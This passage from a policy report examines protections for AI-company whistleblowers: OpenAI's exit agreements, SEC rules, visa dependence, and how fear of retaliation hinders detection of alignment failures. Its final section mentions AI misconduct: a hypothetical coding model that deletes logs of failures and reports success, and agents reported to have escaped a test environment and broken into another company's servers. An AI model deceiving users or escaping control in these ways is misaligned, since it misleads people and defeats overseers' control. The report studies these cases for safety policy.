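An employee in San Francisco has much weaker protection. AIWI confirms that she may use the AI Office's channel but gets no EU protection from retaliation. American law may not protect her either, because California's SB 53 does not cover reports to a European regulator, and section 1102.5 probably does not cover a report that alleges only a breach of the AI Act. Devin Kim's claim that his supervisor tried to avoid European safety tests has the same weakness, though he also reported other problems.

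AIWI suggests that some US workers could get protection through the SEC's whistleblower programme if their information shows that a company misled its shareholders. They would have to follow the SEC's procedure. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the US Supreme Court ruled that the programme's protection from retaliation covers only people who have reported to the SEC, so reporting only to the EU would not be enough.

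The San Francisco employee could report the same danger to the California attorney general and the European AI Office. If she qualified under SB 53, the law would protect her report to the attorney general, but the company might claim that it dismissed her for sending confidential information abroad. Unless she has legal advice covering both California and Europe, her main protection in Europe is that she can report to the AI Office anonymously.

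## How do contracts, equity and leak investigations discourage reports?

Workers may stay silent about a danger, even when the law would protect them, because they have signed a contract that appears to forbid reporting it. Many technology companies require a nondisclosure agreement (NDA), which forbids staff to reveal confidential information. Some also require a nondisparagement agreement, which forbids staff to criticise the company, even if the criticism is true or based on public facts. In 2024, a researcher leaving OpenAI refused to sign such terms, and the public learned that departing employees who refused could lose their shares.

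### OpenAI's exit agreement

OpenAI paid its staff partly in equity, which vested gradually as they worked there. When they left, the company asked them to sign a release. The journalist Kelsey Piper, who obtained the documents for Vox, wrote in a passage republished by the blogger Simon Willison that the release forbade people to criticise OpenAI for the rest of their lives, or even to acknowledge that the nondisclosure agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or signed and broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity.

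Companies routinely cancel unvested shares when someone leaves, but these shares had already vested. A California employment lawyer, quoted by Business Insider, called the threat "egregious and unusual".

OpenAI also gave departing employees only seven days to decide, although the original contract had allowed 60, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fallout* (2024), a critical commentary on the Vox documents. An OpenAI lawyer discouraged one departing employee from consulting an attorney. A lawyer who drafts such contracts told Mowshowitz that nondisparagement clauses were normal for people with equity, but that a seven-day deadline was unacceptable. OpenAI extended the deadline when people objected.

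OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised and wrote that he "did not know this was happening". But he had signed the April 2023 incorporation papers, which contained clawback terms, for the company that held the equity. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* reports that the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, signed the NDA itself. Altman may not have read every clause. It is harder to explain why OpenAI, which says it noticed the problem in February 2024, was still sending similar documents on 29 April.

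### Kokotajlo's refusal and the company's reversal

Daniel Kokotajlo worked on governance and forecasting at OpenAI for two years. He resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly, and he did not sign the release. According to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, he wrote online on 11 May that the equity at stake was about 85 per cent of his family's net worth. News outlets estimated the equity at $1.7 million to $2 million. He was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined, so he risked this money only to keep his right to criticise the company.

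Vox published its first article on 17 May, and OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours. The next day, Altman promised that the company would not take back anyone's vested equity and said it never had. On 23 May, OpenAI repeated the promise in a message to former employees. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), the company also said it would remove the nondisparagement clause from its exit papers and release former staff from it, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual".

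The exception for mutual agreements may be important because it could cover the people who know the most about the company's decisions. Zvi suggested that some senior people had probably negotiated promises of silence on both sides. He also doubted that the message was legally binding.

More than 500 people may have signed OpenAI's exit agreement, according to an estimate AIWI cites, but only five have publicly confirmed their release. OpenAI may have kept its promise to the others too, since most people have little reason to announce their release.

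Anthropic had put similar terms in its standard severance agreements. Co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in July 2024 that the company had been removing them since 1 June, would not enforce the old ones, and would let people reveal that they had signed. The change began about a week after OpenAI's, but the public learned of it only after people started asking about Anthropic's contracts.

AIWI also reports scores from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute's January 2026 AI Safety Index. For public assurances that NDAs and nondisparagement agreements do not block safety reports, Anthropic scored 10 out of 10, and OpenAI and Google scored 7. Meta, xAI and three Chinese developers scored 0. A company that has published no such assurance scores 0, whatever its contracts say.

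### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, less than two weeks after OpenAI's message, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). They wrote that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be ignoring the risks. They asked AI companies to make four commitments:

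- Do not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by interfering with vested equity.
- Give current and former staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
- Let them raise concerns about risks in public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
- Do not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

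The last request is the most controversial, but the signatories accepted that staff should first use an adequate anonymous process if one exists, and should never release confidential information unnecessarily. The European Union's whistleblower directive has a similar rule for people who go public after an authority fails to act.

The four signatories who still worked at OpenAI all stayed anonymous. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee to give his name, and he still leads a research team there. His case shows that a named critic can keep a good job, though perhaps not at every company.

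OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that debate was important. It also pointed to an anonymous hotline it had opened in April. Google did not respond to reporters.

### The complaint to the SEC

In July 2024, the press learned that one or more anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers had complained to the SEC, which enforces US investment law. Their law firm, Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, listed four alleged violations in *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024). The firm said that the nondisparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC, and that staff had to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, keep the agreements themselves secret, and give up government whistleblower rewards.

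The whistleblowers asked the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract that contained an NDA, fine the company for each improper agreement, and make it tell past and current staff about their right to report. OpenAI did not immediately answer questions about the complaint, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. The company has since said it fixed the agreements, as Luskin notes in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*. Luskin was the law firm's press contact when the complaint became public.

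Neither the SEC nor OpenAI has announced an outcome. The SEC may have closed the matter, may still be investigating, or may never have opened a case. The allegation that the contracts broke the law remains untested, but nobody disputes that the exit agreements contained a nondisparagement clause and a threat to equity.

Senator Chuck Grassley (2024) asked Altman how many SEC investigations OpenAI had faced since 2023, and how many employees had asked the company's permission to give information to federal authorities. The number of requests would be hard to interpret. If no employees had asked, they may have had nothing to report, or they may have been afraid to tell the company that they wanted to talk to the government.

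### How each clause works

**NDAs** usually cover much more than trade secrets. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, William Saunders, who signed the letter, distinguishes trade secrets, which could help a competitor copy a system, from other confidential information. The latter includes internal discussions and facts about safety systems that give no competitive advantage. If a researcher reports that her manager postponed a repair, her evidence may consist mostly of such discussions.

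Some NDAs also require people to tell the company if an investigator contacts them. Officials at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, said this gives the company time to prepare its answers and shape its testimony.

**Nondisparagement agreements** bar criticism, even when it is an opinion or based on public facts. Suppose a former employee thinks her old company's published safety report is misleading. She could explain why without revealing any secret, so a nondisclosure agreement would not stop her, but a nondisparagement agreement would.

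Since 2022, California's Silenced No More Act has barred employers from using exit agreements to stop workers from disclosing unlawful acts in the workplace. The act doesn't cover warnings about dangers that break no law.

**Forced arbitration** sends a dispute to a private arbitrator instead of a court. A worker typically signs the clause when she is hired, before she has anything to report. She gives up a jury trial and usually has less power to demand the company's documents. Arbitration can be quicker and cheaper than a lawsuit, which matters to someone without a salary. But the hearing is private, so other employees may never learn that the company punished a colleague for a report, or that the colleague won.

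**Equity in a private company** is hard to sell because the shares have no public market. Employees often have to wait for a tender offer, in which the company arranges for investors to buy shares and can decide which employees take part. An employee with shares valued at $2 million may therefore be unable to use them to pay a lawyer.

According to Zvi's summary of the Vox documents, when some departing employees objected to the threat to cancel their equity, OpenAI threatened to exclude them from future tender offers instead. This may have been safer for the company, because it did not require taking away anything the employees owned. Zvi also noted that OpenAI's promise not to cancel vested equity did not mention tender offers.

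### How much of the loss back pay covers

The remedies in most whistleblower laws suit workers paid mainly in salary. According to self-reported figures cited by Gitau and colleagues, median pay for engineers at Anthropic is about $557,000 a year, with 44 to 57 per cent of it in equity.

Suppose a safety researcher earns $300,000 a year in salary and $300,000 in shares. If her company fires her for a report and she is out of work for a year, she loses $600,000 in pay. If the company also cancels $1.2 million of her vested shares, she loses $1.8 million in total. The table shows how much of each loss she would recover through back pay alone.

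| Remedy | Amount | Share of lost pay ($600,000) | Share of lost pay and vested shares ($1.8 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back pay, salary only | $300,000 | 50% | 17% |
| Double back pay, salary only | $600,000 | 100% | 33% |
| Double back pay, including equity | $1,200,000 | 200% | 67% |

The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would provide double back pay. If back pay counts only salary, that would exactly cover the lost pay of an engineer who receives half her pay in equity, with nothing left over to punish the company. If the company also took vested shares worth twice her lost pay, the award would cover only a third of her loss.

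A court might award the missing shares as ordinary damages. Gitau and colleagues note that courts have allowed this in some employment disputes but have also called such losses speculative. In *Shah v. Skillz*, a California appeals court held that stock options are not wages. The value of the shares is also hard to settle. If the share price triples before the judgment, the $300,000 of shares the researcher would have earned is worth $900,000, and the two sides will argue about which figure to use.

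### Why an unenforceable clause still deters

Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. That may well be true, but it would also be true if the threat had worked, because the company would have no need to carry it out against people who signed. Zvi wrote that everyone signed until Kokotajlo refused.

Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, argue that the fear of a lawsuit can silence people even if the company would lose. Suppose a former employee holds $1.2 million of vested shares and wants to report a danger. Her lawyer thinks a court is only 5 per cent likely to let the company cancel the shares, but a legal fight would cost $150,000. Her expected loss is $60,000 in shares plus the legal costs, or $210,000. Even if she were certain to win, she might have to spend the $150,000, and most of the benefit of her report would go to other people.

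A clause that keeps the agreement itself secret makes the problem worse, because former colleagues cannot compare terms or share the cost of a lawyer. People may also care about their legal position for its own sake. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *The Urgent Case for the AI Whistleblower Protections* quotes Kokotajlo recalling that he and his wife wanted to know whether they were "actually legally in the clear".

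For its report *Protections for Whistleblowers and Others* (2026), GAO, the US Congress's audit office, interviewed officials at the SEC, the FTC, the tax agency and OSHA, and specialists from six organisations that advise whistleblowers or employers. Most of the specialists said that unclear or overly restrictive NDAs discourage reports. They added that courts will probably not enforce very broad ones, but that employees may not know this.

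GAO recorded the opinions of organisations it had chosen by judgment, and did not measure how many people stayed silent because of unenforceable NDAs. Sayidali and colleagues therefore slightly overstate the evidence when they write that GAO "found" that such NDAs chill reporting. FTC officials gave GAO more direct evidence, saying that some people had refused to cooperate with their agency, or had limited what they said, because of an NDA.

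### SEC Rule 21F-17

Most US whistleblower laws help workers only after they have reported a problem and faced retaliation. SEC Rule 21F-17 applies earlier. It prohibits anyone from impeding direct communication with the SEC about a possible securities law violation, including by enforcing a confidentiality agreement or threatening to. The SEC can penalise a company for a restrictive clause even if it never stopped anyone from reporting. The rule also covers private companies, so OpenAI's whistleblowers could use it.

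| SEC enforcement | Number |
|---|---|
| Actions for impeding reports, 2011 to November 2024 | 32 |
| Actions for impeding reports in fiscal 2024, the highest for any year | 11 |
| Actions for retaliation, 2011 to November 2024 | 5 |
| Largest penalty for impeding reports | $18 million |

The SEC has thus acted against restrictive agreements about six times as often as against retaliation. One reason may be that a written clause is easy to prove, while a retaliation case depends on why a manager acted. But 32 actions in about 13 years is a small number for a rule that covers every US employer. The $18 million penalty, which J.P. Morgan Securities paid in 2024, concerned agreements with clients rather than employees.

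None of the other three agencies that GAO examined acts against restrictive NDAs in this way. The FTC has said publicly that clauses blocking its investigations are unenforceable. OSHA refuses to approve settlements that stop a worker from reporting to the government, but it acts against an NDA only if the employer uses it to retaliate.

The main limit of Rule 21F-17 for AI workers is that it protects only communication with the SEC. A contract that bans speaking to any outsider would probably break the rule, because the ban would include the SEC. The company could comply by adding one sentence that allows reports to the SEC, but the contract would still appear to forbid a researcher from telling another regulator that a model could escape its test environment.

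### Proposals to copy the rule and protect equity

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would stop companies from using contracts to waive workers' rights under the act or force their claims into arbitration. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to go further and adopt a version of Rule 21F-17 for AI. It would forbid employers to impose, keep or threaten to enforce any agreement that "could reasonably be understood" to restrict a protected report. This wording would cover even clauses that a court would not enforce, because it depends on how an employee could reasonably understand the agreement rather than on what a court would decide.

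Such a rule needs someone to enforce it, and an employee who stays silent and keeps her job has little reason to sue because she has no lost pay to recover. Gitau and colleagues propose letting the Labor Department fine a company up to 1 per cent of its worldwide annual revenue for each violation. A company with annual revenue of $10 billion could be fined up to $100 million per violation, more than five times the SEC's largest penalty under Rule 21F-17.

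They would also add equity to the bill's definition of back pay. In a separate article, Sayidali and colleagues (three of the same four people) ask Congress to name equity clawback as a form of retaliation. This would help protect the $1.2 million of vested shares in the example above, which double back pay might not cover, however Congress defines the term. Congress would also need to name exclusion from tender offers, because a ban on clawbacks might not stop a company from excluding a whistleblower who still owns her shares.

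### Tracing leaks

OpenAI allegedly uses AI to find out who has spoken to journalists. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, the company's security team gives published articles about OpenAI's internal affairs to a version of ChatGPT that can search internal documents and employees' email and Slack messages. The system looks for files or channels containing the published information and lists who had access to them.

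The allegation comes from one anonymous source who spoke to the news site The Information, and it is unclear whether the tool has ever caught anyone. AIWI presents the allegation as fact in its summary of anonymous cases, and also lists subpoenas that OpenAI sent to nonprofit critics.

Searches like this can narrow the list of suspects to a few people even when each clue is weak. Suppose an article contains facts from three documents, one opened by 300 employees, another by 80 and the last by 25. Perhaps only four people opened all three. The company would then suspect all four, though at least three of them may have done nothing.

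Companies have good reasons to look for leaks, since an employee could be selling secrets to a competitor or a foreign government. But the same search could also expose someone who made a lawful report. For example, if a regulator asks about a particular test, the company could check who had read the results. Specialists from two organisations told GAO that employers who monitor staff communications may find evidence of a report, and that staff need a channel management cannot track. An employee who has heard about the ChatGPT tool may decide not to report rather than risk the company using it on her.

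### What companies need to keep secret

AI companies need to keep technical details from competitors and attackers. Someone who stole a model's weights, for example, could run the model without the company's safeguards. Bullock and Arnold, who support the federal bill, warn that a whistleblower law with no limits could let disgruntled employees give technical secrets to competitors.

A narrow NDA would deal with these risks. It could list what staff must protect, such as model weights, source code, training methods and details that would help an attacker, and state that they may report a danger to a regulator or consult a lawyer. The Right to Warn letter accepts the need to protect trade secrets, so its signatories would probably have few objections to such an NDA.

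Whistleblower Network News' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs* lists the Defend Trade Secrets Act among the laws connected with the complaint. This US law protects people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to the government or a lawyer in order to report a suspected violation of law. A narrow NDA could give the same permission for reports of serious dangers that break no law.

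OpenAI's old exit terms are much harder to defend on security grounds. The confidentiality agreement staff signed when they joined already protected the company's secrets, so a lifelong ban on criticism added nothing to the safety of its models. A company settling a dispute can reasonably want a nondisparagement clause, because it is paying partly to end the argument, but OpenAI asked departing staff to sign in return for shares they had already earned.

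A precise clause could help employers too. OpenAI says it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner over information he had shared. If his contract had listed exactly what he could not share, OpenAI could have pointed to the item he disclosed.

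## How does depending on a work visa affect the choice to report?

An engineer on a temporary work visa can lose the right to live in the United States when she loses her job. This gives her employer power over her even if nobody at the company mentions it. Whistleblower laws generally protect her on the same terms as a citizen, but she may have to leave the country long before she gets a remedy.

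### How three visas tie a worker to an employer

Each of these visas requires a sponsor, normally the employer, to petition the government for the worker. The visa allows the worker to do only the work described in that petition.

| Visa | Typical holder | Moving to another company |
|---|---|---|
| H-1B | Graduate in a specialised job | She can start once the new employer files a petition |
| O-1 | Researcher of "extraordinary ability" | She can start once the government approves a new petition |
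| L-1 | Employee transferred from a foreign branch | She needs a different visa, unless the companies are related |

All three groups currently have a grace period after a dismissal. Shen (2026) describes its terms in *Comment on NPRM to Eliminate Post-Termination Grace Period for Certain Nonimmigrant Workers*, written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. The worker can stay for 60 days or until her authorised stay runs out, whichever comes first. The grace period does not itself allow her to work, and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) can shorten or refuse it in individual cases.

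The grace period starts the day after her employment ends, and employment usually ends on the last day for which the company pays her, according to EIG Law's *USCIS Updates Guidance for Nonimmigrant Workers Following an Employment Termination*. An employer may therefore be able to give her more time by keeping her on the payroll, and could ask her to sign a release in return. U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), the part of DHS that handles petitions, doesn't decide whether the grace period applied until it considers her next application.

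### What happens to a green card application

Many visa holders are also waiting for a green card, which would give them permanent residence and free them from their sponsor, but the usual route to one also depends on the employer. People born in any one country can normally receive at most 7 per cent of employment-based green cards each year, so engineers born in India can wait more than a decade.

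| Stage when she loses her job | What she keeps |
|---|---|
| The government has not approved the employer's green card petition | Usually nothing; a new employer has to start again |
| The government has approved the petition | Her place in the queue, but a new employer has to file its own petition |
| Her own final application has been pending for 180 days | The application, if her new job is in the same or a similar occupation |

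An engineer who expects approval of an immigration petition next month has a strong reason to delay a warning until then, even if the hazard is urgent. Senior AI researchers may be less exposed, because people with outstanding records can petition for themselves.

A pending final application can also give her a separate right to stay and a work permit that isn't tied to one employer. But Faegre Drinker (2026) reports that in December 2025 DHS cut the maximum length of some work permits, including this kind, from five years to 18 months. She would have to renew more often, and a delay could interrupt her new job.

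### The proposal to end the grace period

On 11 September 2026 DHS proposed to abolish the discretionary 60-day grace period. In the official abstract, reproduced in NoticeWatch's *Eliminating the Discretionary 60-Day Grace Period* (2026), DHS argues that this would restore a direct link between a worker's status and her job, and reduce paperwork. The comment period closed on 10 November. The law firm Fragomen notes that the change cannot take effect until DHS has considered the comments and issued a final rule.

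*Ending H-1B Grace Period Fails Cost-Benefit Test* (2026), an analysis by the technology trade group CCIA, cites DHS figures showing that new employers filed petitions within 60 days for 3,795 workers in an average year and 5,178 in fiscal 2025. The figures don't show how many workers failed to find a sponsor in time. CCIA's central estimate of the cost of ending the grace period is about $264 million a year, mostly in lost pay. The estimate does not include harm from hazards that workers are too afraid to report.

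Abolition could also expose a dismissed engineer's next employer to the $100,000 fee that President Trump imposed in September 2025 on H-1B petitions for workers coming from abroad. A federal court struck down the fee, an appeals court agreed, and the government was not enforcing it in August 2026, according to Brown University (2026). But Anderson (2026) reported in *Trump Enacts New Immigration Policies Against H-1B Visa Holders* that the administration renewed it in September 2026.

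Even while the $100,000 H-1B fee was in force, it did not apply to a worker already in the country whom USCIS found eligible to extend her stay. JD Supra's *USCIS Provides Payment Method and Clarification on Applicability of New $100,000 H-1B* says this exemption covered workers changing employers. An engineer who finds a new sponsor within the 60-day grace period after her dismissal would normally qualify. Without the grace period, she would lose her status on the day she was dismissed and probably could not extend it. Her new employer might then have to bring her in from abroad and pay the fee, if the courts let the government collect it.

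DHS has separately proposed a $103,265 fee for petitions that count towards the annual H-1B limit, according to USCIS's *DHS Proposes Additional H-1B Fee* (2026). The law firm Seyfarth notes that petitions to change employer would be exempt. The exemption would help a dismissed H-1B worker, but usually not an L-1 worker who needs a first H-1B to join another company.

### The two timelines

Suppose the engineer who reported the delivery van's late braking holds an H-1B visa. The company dismissed her on 15 June, and she complained to the Labor Department on 1 August.

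| Date | Days after dismissal | Her right to stay | Her complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 June | 0 | Grace period about to start; under the DHS proposal, she must leave | Not yet filed |
| 1 August | 47 | 13 days left | Filed |
| 14 August | 60 | Grace period ends | Under investigation |
| 30 September | 107 | Ended 47 days ago | OSHA's deadline for a first decision |
| 27 February | 257 | Ended 197 days ago | She can move the case to court |

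If she had filed on the day of her dismissal, OSHA's 60-day deadline would have fallen on 14 August, the last day of her grace period. Even if OSHA had met the deadline and upheld her complaint, the decision might not have come until that day. OSHA rarely upholds complaints, so a sensible engineer would spend the grace period looking for a job.

A new employer has to file its petition for her by 14 August, though USCIS can approve it later. Before filing, the employer needs the Labor Department to certify a statement about her pay and conditions, which normally takes about a week. That leaves her around seven weeks to get an offer, while explaining to interviewers why she left.

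An engineer dismissed while on a work visa can apply for visitor status to gain time, but visitors can't work. Shen notes that USCIS has to approve this change before it can decide on a later employer's petition, so applying may delay her next job. She could also continue her complaint from abroad, but if she won reinstatement, she would need a new petition from the company that dismissed her.

### How much visas limit job changes and complaints

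Gitau and colleagues write that many workers at the leading AI companies hold temporary visas, most commonly H-1Bs, but they give no figure. There seems to be no public count of visa holders at AI companies or on their safety teams. Figures for foreign-born researchers are a poor substitute, because many of these researchers already have green cards or US citizenship.

The evidence on job changes is better. In *How Restricted is the Job Mobility of Skilled Temporary Work Visa Holders?* (2019), Jennifer Hunt and Bin Xie used a large government survey of US graduates and found that visa holders changed jobs voluntarily about as often as similar people born in the United States. But visa holders changed jobs much more often when they got a green card, which suggested that being on a visa had reduced their mobility by about 20 per cent.

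That is a real restriction, but workers can still change employers. An AI researcher whom five companies want to hire may find a sponsor in a week. But the study measured people who chose when to leave, whereas a whistleblower who loses her job has to find another before a government deadline, while her former employer may be criticising her. A test engineer with an ordinary CV probably faces more risk than the 20 per cent figure suggests.

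Amanda Grittner and Matthew Johnson studied Secure Communities, a programme that brought local police into immigration enforcement county by county. When a county joined, safety complaints to the government fell at workplaces with Hispanic workers, while injuries there rose. Fear of deportation can therefore stop workers from reporting safety problems even as conditions get worse. But many of these workers had no legal status, or had relatives without it, and an H-1B engineer has less to fear from the police. No published study seems to compare the complaint rates of visa holders and citizens in the same engineering jobs.

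None of the AI, vehicle and robot cases described so far centers on a threat to a worker's visa. This is only weak evidence that visas don't matter, because such cases could easily stay hidden. A manager doesn't have to threaten an engineer who already knows that dismissal could force her to leave the country. She may stay silent, in which case there is no report and no retaliation. If she does report and loses her job, she may accept a confidential settlement in exchange for a few more weeks on the payroll, or leave the country without suing.

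### What existing law offers

The H-1B retaliation rule protects workers who report breaches of the visa programme's own rules. An employer must promise the Labor Department that it will pay an H-1B worker at least the going rate and will not worsen conditions for similar staff. The employer cannot punish a worker for reporting a breach of these promises. If she loses her status because of such a report, USCIS may excuse the lapse when another employer petitions for her.

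The van engineer could use this rule if she had reported that the company underpaid her, but not for a report about brakes.

H-1B, O-1 and L-1 workers who have an approved green card petition but are still waiting in the queue can ask USCIS for a lesser-known one-year work permit because of "compelling circumstances". The agency's guidance gives retaliation by an employer as an example. It does not limit this to retaliation for reports about visas, so an engineer punished for reporting a safety defect could also apply.

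The permit is discretionary, and a worker can't get it until her employer has obtained approval of a green card petition. She must also apply while in status or in a grace period. If DHS abolishes the 60-day grace period, most dismissed workers would be ineligible when they needed the permit.

Beri and Baker suggest granting the S visa, which is for informants, to international AI whistleblowers, particularly to uncover offences outside the United States, such as breaches of export controls. It might suit someone in Taiwan who knows how smugglers get AI chips into China, but it would rarely help a safety engineer, because the law reserves it for people with important information about organised crime or terrorism, and a law enforcement agency has to request it. At most 250 informants can receive one each year.

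### The July 2026 proposal

Gitau and colleagues want Congress to add immigration protection to the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. Under their draft, an employer would commit retaliation if it withdrew or failed to renew a worker's visa petition because of a protected report. A worker who made a "credible showing" that she had lost, or was about to lose, her status because of such retaliation would receive a work permit and a stay of removal, which prevents deportation. Both would last up to two years, and DHS could renew them while her retaliation complaint was pending.

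The draft correctly starts the protection before the Labor Department rules on the complaint. The POWER Act, which Gitau and colleagues describe as a direct precedent for this, is a bill to protect immigrant workers who report abuse. Members of Congress have introduced it several times, but Congress has never passed it. Its wording can be copied, but it provides no evidence about how the protection works in practice.

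An employer that dismisses an H-1B worker has to notify USCIS and normally withdraws the petition. Under the wording, the employer could argue that it withdrew the petition because of the dismissal, not the report. Congress could prevent this argument by covering any loss of status that results from a retaliatory dismissal.

DHS would also have no deadline for its decision. If it took six months to assess the "credible showing", the engineer might already have left. A temporary permit that started when she filed would solve this. Even then, a stay of removal would not restore her H-1B status, so she might still have to leave and return on a new visa when the stay ended.

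In June 2026 DHS proposed to restrict discretionary work permits by limiting them to one year and adding conditions that would end them automatically, according to Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS proposes to limit and clarify eligibility for discretionary employment authorization* (2026). The proposal concerns other groups, such as people whose deportation DHS has chosen to defer, but it suggests that DHS would not adopt the whistleblower permit voluntarily. That may explain the draft's wording that DHS "shall" grant it.

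### Would it invite weak claims?

The draft would make a weak claim more attractive to a visa holder than to a citizen. A visa holder who sent a vague safety warning shortly before losing her job might get a permit to work for any employer, which is in some ways better than the H-1B she lost. A citizen with a weak claim gets nothing unless she wins or the company settles.

This objection is stronger than Gitau and colleagues acknowledge. They require documents showing the report and what the employer did afterwards, but an email and a dismissal letter might be enough. The draft also doesn't end the permit if the complaint fails. If DHS granted the full two years and OSHA dismissed the complaint after 60 days, the worker might keep the permit for another 22 months.

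Congress could fix most of this without abandoning the idea:

- Require a report of a specific danger, made before the worker learned that she might lose her job.
- Require some evidence of a link, such as close timing or a manager's angry reply.
- End the permit 60 days after a final decision against her.

Wrongly refusing a permit would also do much more harm than wrongly granting one. An engineer whom DHS wrongly refuses may have to leave the country during the investigation, and her colleagues will see what happened to her, whereas a wrongly granted permit lets someone the government had already admitted stay and work for a few more months. With the three changes above, the permit's benefits would probably outweigh the harm from the weak claims it attracted.

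### The United Kingdom and the European Union

British rules are similar to the current American ones. An employer has to tell the Home Office when a sponsored worker leaves her job, and the Home Office then normally cuts her visa to 60 days. But a dismissed whistleblower who asks a tribunal for interim relief might get a ruling before she has to leave the country. It is less clear whether an order to keep paying her would also preserve her visa. AI researchers with a Global Talent visa avoid the problem because that visa does not depend on an employer.

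The EU gives sponsored workers more time after they lose a job. A highly qualified worker with an EU Blue Card can generally be unemployed for three months before a country may withdraw the card, or six months if she has held it for at least two years. Denmark and Ireland do not issue Blue Cards. An engineer in Munich who has held a card for three years would therefore have six months. That would cover the three months the authorities normally have to respond to her safety report, but probably not a full court case over her dismissal.

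## What does fear of retaliation do to the detection of alignment failures inside companies?

Engineers who fear for their jobs, shares or visas may keep quiet about a model that misbehaves. Research in other industries suggests that frightened workers report less and that hazards can get worse as a result. The same probably happens at AI companies, but nobody has measured how many alignment failures they miss for this reason.

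### The path of a warning

Suppose an engineer at an AI company is reading the logs of a new coding model. In 3 of 4,000 runs, the model deleted the record of a failed attempt and then told the user everything had worked. Several steps have to happen before the company changes the model, and fear of retaliation can interfere with each.

1. The engineer has to look closely. Three odd runs are easy to skip, and if bad results have caused her trouble before, she may not run the extra tests that would produce more of them.
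2. She has to decide that the result matters. The model may be hiding its failures, or a clean-up script may be deleting files by accident. The second explanation is more attractive if the first would delay a launch.
3. She has to report it. Fear can weaken a report without stopping it, so that "the model hides its failures" becomes "some logging anomalies".
4. A manager has to act. The manager has a boss too, and may be just as afraid of causing a delay.
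5. The company has to fix the cause. It could quickly train the model to stop deleting logs, but the model might then hide failures in some other way. Somebody would have to come back and say that the fix had failed.

Only the third step looks like whistleblowing. The others are ordinary work, and OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) recommends raising most AI safety concerns "through normal business channels", such as research and launch discussions. A colleague's firing could therefore affect what engineers look for and how they describe what they find, even if none of them decides to suppress a report.

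An alignment failure can easily look like a weak warning at first, because it is rare and has a plausible innocent explanation. Fear of retaliation may therefore stop engineers from reporting real failures along with weak warnings. Stopping only the weak warnings might do little harm, since many odd results are bugs and a company that halted work for each of them would get little done.

### Evidence that outsiders do not see

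Outsiders can test a released model, but they normally cannot see earlier versions, training logs or how a company uses a model internally before release. Transformer points out that many potentially catastrophic risks could emerge during this internal use.

Outsiders also cannot easily tell whether a company tested a model properly. In 2024, Anthropic found that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting the model reason step by step before it answers, according to the log of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2026). Without these techniques, a dangerous model can score low enough to seem safe. Anthropic thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low, and it published the lapse itself. If it had not, probably only its own staff would have known.

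The escape of OpenAI's agents from their test environment became hard to keep secret in July 2026 because the agents broke into another company's servers. If they had stopped after escaping, the evidence might have existed only in OpenAI's logs.

### Five engineers and one failure

A simple model shows how much fear of retaliation could reduce detection. Suppose five engineers see the same failure, and each independently reports it with probability 0.3. The chance that all five stay silent is 0.7⁵, or about 17 per cent, so the chance of at least one report is 83 per cent. If fear cuts each engineer's probability to 0.1, the chance of at least one report falls to 41 per cent. At that lower probability, 17 engineers would have to see the failure to bring the chance back to 83 per cent.

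If *n* engineers each report with probability *p*, the chance of at least one report is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This assumes that the engineers decide independently, which is unlikely if they work on the same team and have all watched the company fire a colleague.

The last column of the table allows for shared fear. Half the time the team feels safe and each engineer reports with probability 0.2, and the other half nobody reports, so each engineer's average probability is still 0.1.

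| Engineers who see the failure | Probability 0.3 each | Probability 0.1 each | Average of 0.1, with shared fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 51% | 19% | 18% |
| 5 | 83% | 41% | 34% |
| 10 | 97% | 65% | 45% |

With shared fear, the chance of a report in this example can never exceed 50 per cent, however many engineers see the failure. If all five always make the same choice, the chance is the same as for a single engineer, which is 30 per cent if they are calm and 10 per cent if they are frightened. A company that relies on many observers should therefore worry more about a public dismissal, which frightens everyone at once, than about one timid engineer.

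The model uses invented probabilities and treats a vague message to a manager as a full report. It also leaves out how engineers affect each other. Each may assume that another will report, so adding observers can make every engineer less likely to report.

### What research on internal reporting found

The largest study of internal reporting used data from NAVEX, a company that runs whistleblower hotlines. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch examined nearly two million reports from about 1,000 US public companies, according to Audit Analytics' *Considering Internal Whistleblower Systems When Evaluating External Risk*. They measured how many people used each system, how much detail the reports contained and how often managers followed up.

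Companies whose internal whistleblowing systems were used more faced fewer lawsuits, according to Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing*. In the 2018 version of the study, a one-standard-deviation increase in use (roughly the difference between an average company and one that ranks above five in six others) was associated with 6.9 per cent fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4 per cent less paid in settlements over three years. The later version also linked more reports to fewer and smaller government fines.

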